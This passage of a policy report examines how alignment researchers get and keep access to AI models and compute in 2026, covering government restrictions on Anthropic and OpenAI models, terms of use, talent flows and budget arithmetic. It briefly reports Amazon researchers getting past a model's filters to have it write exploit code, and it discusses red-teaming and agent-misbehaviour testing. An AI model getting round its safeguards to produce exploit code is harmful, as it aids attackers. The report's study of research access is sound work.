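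The finding on duration describes the pages more reliably, but it understates what is known about how long access lasts. NAIRR is among the six schemes with no stated duration, although its project rules have set limits of six or twelve months. The finding on results may overcount the schemes that measure them. Lavinda credited three schemes with a measure, but one of these was OpenAI's offer of free accounts to academics, and its figures describe scientists' use of ChatGPT in general. At most two of the ten schemes therefore track what their own recipients do.

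Lavinda also described her own case, at a US university she does not name. A company had awarded her a workspace with 25 places. The university required staff to contact its technology department before acquiring even free AI tools, so she wrote to ask whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted data. The system automatically created a ticket, but after 18 days she had received no answer, no request for documents and no sign of who would decide. The university still had not replied when she published the study.

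One case can show that such delays happen, but not how common they are. Lavinda chose and recorded this one herself, including the request date, and she could not see whether anyone was working on the request. Eighteen days is also not long for an institution, since NAIRR allows up to three months to decide on a proposal. But NAIRR applicants wait before their projects start, whereas Lavinda already had her award. An alignment researcher might wait longer, because her request could involve sending a model harmful prompts or trying to get past its filters, which a cautious technology department would want to examine.

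### Withdrawn and restricted access in 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which went to the public with strong safety filters, and Mythos 5, which has fewer filters and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using either version, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of American export-control powers of this kind.

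The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, who had found a way around Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and the flaws minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk that other public models didn't pose. The government has not published its evidence, and Anthropic was defending its own product. But if Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, the order cut off every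 legitimate user and did little to hinder attackers.

The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Fortune (2026) quotes a Commerce Department spokesman, Benno Kass, as saying that officials had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for about three of the 22 days after its release.

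OpenAI faced a similar restriction before its model reached the public. At the administration's request, it released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June only to roughly 20 customers whom officials had approved, O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default" and expected a wider release within weeks. Sam Altman had told staff much the same in a memo, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

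The legal basis was weak. An executive order of 2 June had set up government reviews of up to 30 days before a model's release, but described companies' participation as voluntary. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were choosing users company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." The administration's defenders blamed Anthropic, which had itself warned that Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws that hackers could use.

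In July the arrangement spread to the companies' own partner lists. Officials now had to approve the organisations that received restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a CNBC report cited in Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). The White House called this voluntary too, but CNBC's sources disagreed. In August officials met technology companies to settle a review process that would cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Alignment researchers could expect little from approved lists drawn up for cybersecurity. Anthropic described the first recipients of the restored Mythos 5 as "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", which would not include a university group studying deception.

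In August, five researchers told TechCrunch that they had lost their places in Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved people fuller use of OpenAI's models for security work. OpenAI blamed a technical error and asked them to verify their identities again, according to a summary of the report in SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. SentiSense found no evidence that the withdrawals were connected to OpenAI's decision that same week to pause some of its training over security worries, although the timing made them look deliberate. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but even an accidental loss of access can interrupt a researcher's experiment.

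On 1 September, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they would keep restricting access to their strongest cyber tools. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI planned to release its new model, Astra, broadly but give only a limited group of testers access to its full cyber abilities (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026).

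Later that month the restrictions extended to the UK AI Security Institute, which usually tests new models before their release. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes an unnamed official explaining that "they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives another reason, that officials wanted to be sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received them. Both articles rely on the same Politico report, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

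The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not previously shut out the British institute, which Anthropic says helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. By the time Politico's report came out, the companies had already launched the models in question, and the institute had lost its chance to examine them before release.

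The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give the institute early access without going against the administration's wishes. By December the institute was testing unreleased models again, and anyone could buy access to Anthropic's Fable models. The most capable cyber versions were still restricted to approved users. The companies or the administration could change any of these arrangements.

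### When the model changes under the researcher

Even researchers who keep their access may be unable to repeat an experiment if the company retires the model or service they used. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a code-writing model on which many published papers relied. It kept the model running for researchers after they protested. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by using OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o. Once OpenAI stops offering that service for the model, no outsider will be able to repeat the original experiment, although anyone can still repeat the later versions on open-weight models.

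Developers retire models because old ones occupy GPUs that could serve paying customers. Storing the weights costs much less, and Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. Researchers could therefore replicate a study on a retired model, but only if Anthropic agrees to run the model again.

A product can also change while its name stays the same. When Fable's filters block a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. If a researcher misses the notices, her results will mix two models:

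measured rate = (1 − *f*) × Fable's rate + *f* × Opus's rate

Here *f* is the share of requests that go to Opus. If Fable would comply with 10 per cent of a set of requests, Opus would comply with 20 per cent, and the filters redirect 30 per cent of them at random, she will measure 13 per cent and attribute it to Fable. Discarding the redirected requests does not fully solve the problem, because the filters pick out the requests that look most dangerous, and the rest are a poor guide to how Fable itself would respond to a real attacker.

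The filter that Anthropic added at the end of June also flags harmless coding requests more often than the previous one did. If one team ran a coding test on Fable 5 on 10 June and another ran the same test on 10 July, they could therefore get different results even if the model's weights had not changed. Evaluators need to know when a developer changes the filters.

### Forbidden tests and delayed results

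Terms of use commonly forbid customers from bypassing safety measures, extracting a model's workings or using its outputs to train a competing model. These rules protect companies from attackers and copycats, but they also cover much of what safety researchers do, since testing the reliability of a filter requires trying to get past it.

The company cannot always tell the two apart from the prompts, so it relies on automatic limits. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its cyber models when suspicious activity passes a set threshold, according to its instructions for developers. If an organisation does not label its requests by user, everyone in it can lose access. One student's experiment could stop the work of a whole laboratory, or of several laboratories if they share a university account. Labelling each user's requests is an easy precaution. For individual access, OpenAI's troubleshooting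 page for the programme, now called Daybreak Access, lists account-security requirements and identity verification.

Developers do invite some tests. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it opened a scheme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit ways around the model's cyber filters. The scheme doesn't extend a similar invitation to researchers studying whether the model lies to its users.

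The events of June may also make researchers hesitate to report flaws in models. Amazon's researchers found a weakness, and within days of the model's release hundreds of millions of people had lost access to it. There is no sign that the researchers wanted that outcome. But an academic whose project depends on a model now has a reason not to report its flaws, or at least to wait until she has finished her experiments.

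Specialist evaluators inside the companies can usually publish, subject to the redactions described earlier, though OpenAI can also ask them to wait. A short delay is reasonable when a report would help attackers exploit an unfixed flaw, and computer security researchers often wait about 90 days. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days, so a finding held back for 90 days would have appeared after the company had moved customers to the newer version. The finding would still be useful to science, but it would come too late to help anyone decide whether to use the model.

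Employees have the deepest access but the least protection if they publicly disagree with the company. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn for what it called a "breach of trust", after they had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired. An outside evaluator who criticized the company in the same way could lose access to the models but would keep her job.

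### Making access dependable

Reformers have proposed legal protection for good-faith research, guaranteed periods of access, an independent body to select researchers, and access required by law. Each of these would have helped with only some of the problems of 2026.

| Remedy | June order on foreign nationals | August loss of cyber access | September request about UK testing | Retired or altered models | Tests that the terms forbid |
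|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection for good-faith research | No help | No help | No help | No help | Strong help |
| Guaranteed access period | Could restore lost time afterwards | Strong help | No help | Strong help | No help |
| Independent selection of researchers | No help | A route for appeals | No help | No help | Helps if the body can approve tests |
| Access required by law | Helps only if the law also limits government orders | Strong help | Probably some help | Helps if the law covers old versions | Strong help |

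**Legal protection** would stop a company from suing researchers who test its models responsibly. In March 2024, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter asking companies for this protection and for a promise not to suspend the accounts of people doing such work. The promise matters more day to day, because a suspension takes effect at once and costs the company nothing, while lawsuits are rare and slow.

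Good faith is hard to define. An attacker can claim to be a researcher, and a company that tolerates harmful requests from anyone who claims to be testing weakens its own filters. Advance registration would help. A researcher could describe the planned tests, use a labelled account, avoid real victims and report serious flaws to the developer before publishing. Computer security offers a precedent. In 2022, the US Justice Department adopted a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But that policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue a researcher or close their account.

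Guaranteed access periods would suit universities best, because their projects last for years and developers replace models within months. A company could agree by contract to keep a fixed version of a model available for perhaps two years, give notice of any change to the model's filters, restore access by a set deadline if it is cut off in error, and extend the period to make up for the interruption. The company would need an exception for models that prove dangerous, and it could not promise to maintain access against a government order.

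The cost need not be large. Developers do not publish the sizes of their models, but running a model as large as Kimi K3 on 24 H100s for one week each quarter would cost about US$48,000 a year. Researchers could save their replications for those weeks. A funder that buys credits for hundreds of projects is well placed to make this guarantee a condition of the purchase.

**Independent selection** addresses a different weakness, which is that a company, or since July a government official, can choose who sees a restricted model without giving reasons. OpenAI had not named any of its roughly 20 approved customers when it announced the June release. An outside board, like the one Bucknall and Trager proposed, could publish its criteria, hear appeals and rule on whether a redaction protects a real secret. Researchers could also contact it when an automatic system cuts them off. However, the board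 could distribute only the access companies agreed to provide, and a board appointed by one government might favour that country's researchers.

**A legal right of access** is the only one of these remedies that a developer could not withdraw. The UK institute has no such right. A British law requiring early testing would have given the companies a strong reason to decline the White House's request in September, which was not an order. A binding American order would have been harder to resist, and the companies would have had to choose between breaking one country's law and keeping the model out of Britain.

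In the United States, a law would have to restrain the government as well as the companies. Anthropic accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". For researchers, such a law could require written reasons, set a date by which an emergency order lapses, and let named safety teams keep working on a model under supervision while it is off the market. The last provision would be valuable because outside researchers have good reason to study a model that officials consider too dangerous for the public. Opponents could fairly object that each additional team increases the risk of a leak.

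None of these would have resolved Lavinda's request, which was waiting at her own university. She recommends that universities publish who decides on outside awards of AI access, what evidence they need, how long they take and how to appeal. She also wants schemes to report how many awards researchers use, how long they take to start, whether their universities have approved the work, whether it is still going after a set period, such as 90 days, and who is responsible for the people they add. A funder could require its grantees to report this information without waiting for legislation or the companies' consent.

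Until access becomes more dependable, the safest projects on closed models are those that would still be useful if access ended. The team would develop its test on an open-weight model, run it on the closed model as early as possible, and save every reply with the date, the model version and any notice that a filter had intervened. Other researchers could then check the analysis even if the closed model was no longer available, though they could not ask it new questions.

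## Which people and institutions end up doing the research

A funder who pays for a researcher's training cannot control where she works afterwards. When a government offers free time on a supercomputer, researchers at poorer universities may not apply for it.

### Where AI researchers go

Companies still hire most people with new AI doctorates in North America, but their share has fallen. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 62.75 per cent of those who finished an AI doctorate in the United States or Canada in 2024 went into industry, 31.59 per cent into academia and 1.96 per cent into government. The rest were self-employed, unemployed or in other positions. Excluding this last group, industry's share was 65 per cent, down from a peak of 77 per cent in 2022.

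The number of people involved is small. Industry hired 280 graduates in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while academia went from 79 to 145, so universities absorbed most of the increase. Stanford HAI considers this evidence against a brain drain from academia. That is true of first jobs, but some first academic jobs are temporary, and the figures leave out professors who quit later. Government hired only nine of the 2024 graduates, far too few to staff a North American equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute.

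Over a longer period, AI researchers have moved away from universities. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 US AI researchers to official employment records and found that the share in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. However, they counted every employer outside higher education as industry, so a professor who left for a non-profit evaluator such as METR would be counted the same way as one who joined Google.

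*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 computer science authors around the world. In 2005, about 61 per cent of those with doctorates were working in academia three years after graduating. By 2020 that share had fallen to 47 per cent, and the share at six large technology firms had doubled to 11 per cent. The six firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

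A fellowship that helps newcomers publish also makes them easier for companies to find. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people whose first submission to a leading AI conference was accepted with similar people whose submission was rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers.

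Having a paper accepted made male students more likely to join a top firm and female students more likely to get a tenure-track job, the usual route to a permanent professorship. Akcigit and colleagues found that, by the end of their study period, women made up 29 per cent of AI researchers in academia and 23 per cent in industry. If alignment research moves further into companies, it may include fewer women.

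None of these studies reports on alignment researchers separately. The best evidence on them is a MATS survey of its former fellows from the third quarter of 2025, which got 123 replies. Depending on the cohort, between half and more than four-fifths worked for organisations focused on AI safety, including non-profits and companies. People with successful careers in the field were probably more likely to answer. MATS also lists the share at a "frontier lab", but the figures are implausible. In one cohort of 18, all supposedly worked at a frontier lab and 94 per cent at an AI safety organisation. The survey therefore cannot show how many fellows stayed independent of the AI companies.

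### Pay, computing power and models

Pay is the best-measured reason for leaving a university. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry earned US$1.94 million in 2021, up from US$595,000 twenty years earlier, after adjusting for inflation. The top 1 per cent in academia earned US$392,000, up from US$301,000. Few people get such offers, but researchers who left academia for good saw their earnings rise by 63 per cent relative to similar people who changed jobs within it.

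*Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (Lang, Zhukov and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 40 recruiters on why foreign AI workers move to the United States. Here too, pay came first. It was the main factor according to 53 per cent of the recruiters, while 30 per cent chose career growth, which included both access to frontier research and the chance to start a company. The survey was about moving between countries, so it is only indirect evidence on why professors leave.

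Academics talk more about research conditions. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, named computing power and data, along with the prospect of IPOs, as things that draw faculty to AI companies, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). The most relevant case for alignment is Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind. She said she needed the data, computing power and budget for frontier safety research, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

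Compute and model access are plausibly among the reasons people leave universities, but nobody has shown how many would have stayed if their university had offered more of either. Someone who leaves for a much larger salary may prefer to give GPUs as the reason, and professors who stay have an obvious reason to tell governments that more computing power would keep their colleagues. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that public compute may matter as much as traditional research subsidies, but they measured pay and jobs, not how much computing each researcher had.

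Few researchers who leave seem likely to return. Joey Gonzalez, another Berkeley professor, expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information (张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*). He said it would be very hard to give up the companies' resources to work with graduate students who had little equipment. His prediction fits the figures 爱范儿 cites from Akcigit's study, in which about 70 per cent of those who moved were still at companies five years later.

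Before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often let established professors keep part-time university positions, so they could continue teaching while using the company's computers. Professors disagree about whether these joint posts have become rarer, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). A funder could help preserve them by paying the university's share of the salary, on condition that the professor can publish and supervise students.

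### What a move to a company costs and gains

Some academics see each departure as a loss of independent expertise. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Frazier and Bharat Chandar warn that society could lose the knowledge it needs to govern what the companies build. Company researchers also use models months ahead of any the public can see, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge what they are told. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that industry's dominance already affects which safety questions researchers investigate.

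The publication record supports part of this argument. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers published 65 per cent fewer papers a year after leaving academia for good. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six firms with people who took tenure-track jobs, and estimated that joining a firm reduced publications by about 57 per cent after five years, or 46 per cent for AI papers alone. Some of those who joined may have published more than usual beforehand to attract an offer, which would exaggerate the fall.

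Studies disagree about whether the papers researchers still publish after moving to industry are worse. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined top firms produced a larger number of highly cited AI papers than before, but fewer in the rest of computer science. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move.

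Others see the same moves as alignment research going where the models are. OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o, for instance, required access to the model's weights. A move that takes a researcher from a university can also bring someone new to the field, as may be the case with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Tsimerman announced he was joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics.

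Researchers inside a company may also be able to change what it does. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic from within. Some employees who resigned were less hopeful. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, from the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), summarises the complaints of eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind interviewed by New York magazine. Employees said that managers listened carefully and promised changes, then did not make them. Some of the eight thought they could study AI's effects on jobs better from outside. Other former employees have founded AVERI, an independent auditing organisation.

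The value of a researcher's move to an AI company depends heavily on the job. An interpretability researcher who gains access to a frontier model and publishes what she finds is probably more useful there than at a university with four GPUs. Someone who stops publishing, or switches to making models more capable, is a loss to a funder who paid for alignment research. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an October 2024 review, listed three early fellows who said they were working on AI capabilities. Two worked on pre-training at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment work. Funders who record only that a former fellow works "in AI safety" cannot distinguish these cases, so they should also ask about her role and whether she can publish.

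### Who uses the public machines

One advantage of funding compute is that researchers cannot take a national supercomputer with them when they leave for a company. But the universities that already do the most research also use these machines the most. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, R1 institutions, the most research-intensive US universities, had about 71 per cent of the users of national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

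The two shares are close, which suggests where the inequality arises. The average R1 user had only about 1.2 times as much computing time as the average user elsewhere:

(75 ÷ 71) ÷ (25 ÷ 29) ≈ 1.2

Researchers at other institutions who become users therefore do fairly well. The larger difference is in how many become users, so giving existing users bigger allocations would do little to spread access.

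R1 universities also differ in how much they spend on computing research. NSF's EPSCoR programme supports states that have historically received little federal research money, many of them largely rural. In Allen and Taufer's analysis of 146 R1 institutions, the median university in those states spent US$6.1 million on computing research in the 2024 financial year, compared with US$14.9 million in other states. A university can therefore be one of the country's leading research institutions and still struggle to hire the engineers that a large AI project needs.

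Free computing time has a price in working hours. Someone has to find the programme, estimate the GPU-hours, write a data plan and get the university's approval. NAIRR's proposal is short, but applicants also need a research grant, and winning one takes far longer. NSF's overall success rate for grant proposals fell from 26 to 19 per cent in the 2025 financial year. On average, the time spent for each successful grant is:

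hours per award = hours per proposal ÷ chance of success

If each proposal takes a professor 40 hours, the average time she would spend on proposals per award rose from about 154 hours to 211. At a university whose staff do half the work, she would spend about 105 hours. A professor with a heavy teaching load and no such help may sensibly decide not to apply.

Experience widens the gap because NAIRR's reviewers asked whether a team could use a large machine, which teams usually learn by using one. The reviewers had good reason to ask, since an inexperienced team can waste GPU-hours. Some grant programmes also ask universities to commit their own money, staff or facilities in advance. Others leave little time to form a partnership. For example, the US Department of Energy opened a US$293 million competition for AI in science in March 2026, with a first deadline about six weeks later.

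Allen and Taufer work at public universities in Wyoming and Tennessee and base part of their account on their own experience. They treat the effect on research quality as a question for the field to study. Still, their description of the process is convincing, because each award helps a university pay for the staff and equipment that make the next one easier to win.

### Rules on institutions and countries

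Programs that fund access to models can be just as selective. Some restrict applicants by institution, some by country, and some leave out people who cannot travel.

| Route | Who can use it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Empire AI | Member universities in New York State | Time on a shared cluster |
| OpenAI's free academic accounts | Academics at selected universities with high research activity | Use of a closed model through OpenAI's apps |
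| National Deep Inference Fabric | People with a US affiliation, or a collaborator who has one | Access to the internals of large open-weight models |
| EuroHPC | Researchers in participating countries | Time on European supercomputers |
| Alignment Project | Applicants from 42 countries in the first round; winners from eight | Money and cloud credits |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | Fellows who can work in Berkeley or London | Mentoring, a stipend and US$8,000 a month for compute |
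| Downloaded open-weight models | Anyone, subject to the model's licence | Full access to the weights, but no machine to run them |

OpenAI's rule favours the same kind of university that already dominates the public machines. The rule probably makes applicants easier to check, but a professor at a teaching college, who has fewer alternatives, would gain more from a free account. The Alignment Project is open to a much wider range of people, but applicants from at least 34 of the 42 countries won nothing in the first round. That could reflect the quality or number of proposals from each country, so it is not evidence of bias, but it does show that an open call doesn't guarantee a wide spread of grants.

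A researcher in a country with neither a large public machine nor a frontier company can do useful evaluation work if she can pay for an API. The comparison of refusal rates described earlier would cost about US$38. Interpretability research is more expensive. At US$3 per GPU-hour, a steering study that needs 3,000 GPU-hours would cost US$9,000, and ten hours with Kimi K3 on 24 rented GPUs would cost US$720. Downloading Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes over a 20-megabit-per-second home connection would take about a week, so it would be better to load the model directly onto the rented machine.

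A collaborator in the United States could get her free access to the National Deep Inference Fabric, but she would then depend on someone else's interest in her question. Allen and Taufer describe a similar problem in EPSCoR states, where researchers may find it easier to join a large project as partners than to lead one.

She could also move abroad. MATS announced that its autumn 2026 fellowship would provide housing, meals and, at its Berkeley office, help with immigration. A doctorate at an American university is a longer route, and 55 per cent of the people who earned one in AI-related software fields in 2024 were not US residents. Stanford HAI expects fewer such graduates in future because the federal government has been revoking student visas and discouraging foreign applicants. Moving to the United States would not guarantee her access to closed models, because the US order of June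 2026 also covered foreign nationals inside the country.

Emigrating may be best for a researcher but leave her country with less expertise. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes a serious brain drain that has left relatively few AI professors on the continent. Fellowships for Africans abroad and other schemes to attract people back have not stopped the losses. The University of Cape Town is leading an AI computing initiative for African higher education, which could give some researchers a reason to stay. Alignment funders could also let fellows keep their compute allowance after they return home, because a rented GPU works as well from Nairobi as from Berkeley.

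### Measures to widen participation

The US system for sharing NSF-funded computers, now called ACCESS, offers allocations in tiers. Newcomers can quickly get a small allocation for a first project, then apply for more once they have results. This is a good way to help applicants who lack experience. ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions across all 50 states, and NAIRR has also reached every state. But an institution counts as served even if only one person there uses the system, and these figures don't measure whether newcomers finished their experiments or went on to larger allocations.

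The 71 per cent figure is not enough to tell whether tiers help, because most of the period it covers came before ACCESS replaced its predecessor in 2022. NSF could calculate the same share for each year since then. A fall would be encouraging, though other changes, such as growing interest in AI at smaller universities, might also explain it.

There is even less evidence for the other remedies. Training courses and support engineers address real obstacles, but Allen and Taufer report no measured effect of either on who gets computing time. NSF announced its regional hubs only in August 2026, so there are no results yet. More new PhDs are going into academia, but this doesn't prove that public compute keeps people there, because the rise had begun by 2023, before NAIRR opened.

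A programme could test fairly cheaply whether support engineers make a difference. It could offer a random half of first-time applicants from non-R1 institutions an engineer's help with the proposal and the first month of computing. It would then compare how many in each half won an allocation, completed the planned experiment and applied again. To include people who would otherwise never apply, it would have to make the offer before they wrote a proposal, perhaps through their departments.

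Some existing support may disappear before anyone tests it. NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027, and the new NAIRR operations centre is still working out how the permanent programme will run. NSF has also archived its latest call for a grant scheme that helped early-career computer scientists, including those outside the leading research universities. A free compute allocation is of limited use to those researchers if they can no longer get a grant to fund the rest of the project.

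## What a fixed budget buys

A funder with US$10 million for academic alignment research must divide it among salaries, computing time and model access. Prices from late 2026 show how much of each the money would buy. The best mix depends on the experiments, because one team can run out of GPU-hours while another has thousands it cannot use.

### People, GPU-hours and credits at 2026 prices

Researchers are the hardest input to price. MATS's 2026 stipend comes to about US$60,000 a year, while Anthropic pays its fellows at an annual rate of about US$200,000. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a comparison of AI models with human researchers, priced expert time at US$119 an hour, or US$238,000 for a 2,000-hour year. Stipends exclude supervision, benefits and university overheads, so US$200,000 a year is a reasonable round figure for the average full cost per member of a team of students,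 postdoctoral researchers and engineers.

In mid-October, customers were paying US$2.74 an hour to rent an H100 GPU, while the median advertised price was US$3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Newer chips cost much more, with Nvidia's B200 at US$9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

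Prices vary most for model credits. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do research tasks on its own, runs cost an average of US$101 in API charges. At the cheap end, *CloudGPU API Pricing* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, at US$1.08 per million output tokens from one provider.

| Purchase | Price | What US$10 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at MATS's stipend | US$15,000 for three months | 167 researcher-years |
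| Researchers at full cost | US$200,000 a year | 50 researcher-years |
| H100s at the price customers paid | US$2.74 an hour | 3.6 million GPU-hours, or 417 chips for a year |
| H100s at the advertised price | US$3.53 an hour | 2.8 million GPU-hours, or 323 chips for a year |
| B200s | US$9.52 an hour | 1.1 million GPU-hours, or 120 chips for a year |
| Agent runs with Opus 4.8 | US$101 a run | 99,000 runs |
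| Output from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | US$1.08 per million tokens | 9.3 trillion tokens |

Researchers with money for compute may not find GPUs to rent. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of companies that rent out GPUs, reported in September that "GPU supply has gone to zero". That is an exaggeration, since EconoTimes counted 36 advertised offers a few weeks later, but a university that needs hundreds of chips at once could struggle to rent them at any listed price.

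Buying hardware is cheaper than renting if a group will keep it busy. Khandelwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that a machine with eight A100s cost less than US$200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about US$650,000. Even if a group could rent at the same hourly rate and pay only for the hours it used, buying would save money if it used the machine for more than about 31 per cent of those five years. Electricity and repairs would raise that threshold.

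Grant rules generally let academics pay for model use, but overheads can make it expensive. Coefficient Giving's grants can cover API credits, and NSF lets applicants budget for computer services if their university normally charges for them directly. But under the US government's general grant rules, as revised in 2024, universities usually add overheads to services such as credits and cloud time, but not to large equipment. At an overhead rate of 50 per cent, US$100,000 of credits uses US$150,000 of a grant, while a US$100,000 server uses US$100,000. Some universities waive overheads on cloud computing. A funder that wants researchers to use closed models should make sure such waivers also cover API credits, or buy the credits itself and hand them out.

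### Two programmes with the same split

Suppose the funder spends US$6 million to hire 15 people for two years and the other US$4 million on computing or credits. Whether that is a good split depends on what the 15 people study.

**Interpretability on an open-weight model.** At US$3 an hour, US$4 million buys 1.33 million GPU-hours. Keeping one shared copy of Kimi K3 running on 24 H100s for two years would use about 420,000 of them and leave 913,000. The 15 researchers form five teams, and each team wants to retrain the model to have a known hidden behaviour, as Donnelly and colleagues did with a much smaller one. Each also needs a comparison model trained on neutral data, which makes ten training runs in all. If a run takes ten days on 560 GPUs, the programme needs:

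10 runs × 560 GPUs × 240 hours = 1,344,000 GPU-hours

The GPU-hours would run out after six of the ten runs, with nothing left for sparse autoencoders or for runs that fail. Completing the plan would take another US$1.3 million, about the cost of three researchers for the two years.

The shortage disappears if the teams study a 27-billion-weight model like the one Donnelly and colleagues used. With six GPUs per run, ten runs of the same length would use 14,400 GPU-hours and cost about US$43,000. The researchers' time would then be the limit, and the funder should have spent most of the US$4 million on more researchers. Before dividing a budget between researchers and compute, a funder therefore needs to ask applicants which model they plan to study and whether they will retrain it.

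**Evaluation of closed models as agents.** At US$101 a run, US$4 million pays for almost 40,000 runs. If a person needs an hour to check each run, reading what the agent did and deciding whether it misbehaved or just failed at the task, checking them all would take almost 40,000 hours. At 1,600 working hours a year per researcher, the team has 48,000 hours over two years. That would leave about 8,000 hours for designing the tests, building the simulated environments, analysing the results and writing papers. The team would run out of working hours before it ran out of credits, and would probably leave some credits unspent.

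An AI grader could read the transcripts while people checked a tenth of them, which would cut human checking to 4,000 hours. But Nayan and colleagues' findings changed with the grading method, so the team would have to test its grader against human judgements before relying on it, and again for each new kind of misbehaviour.

The cost also depends on the size of the effect the team wants to detect. Detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 10 to 20 per cent takes about 400 runs, which cost roughly US$40,000. The team could afford 99 such comparisons, which is probably more than 15 people could design well. Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 per cent takes 7,600 runs and costs US$768,000, so the credits would cover only five comparisons, fewer than the team could design.

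The developer's timetable can limit testing more than staff or compute does. If the team gets a model one week before its release, 15 people working 40 hours each can check 600 runs, which cost about US$61,000. Most of the compute credits would then be useless for tests that could still influence the release.

### When compute gets cheaper

Economists describe choices like these with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. The standard version for two inputs that can partly replace each other is:

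*Y* = *A*[*aLʳ* + (1 − *a*)*Kʳ*]^(1/*r*)

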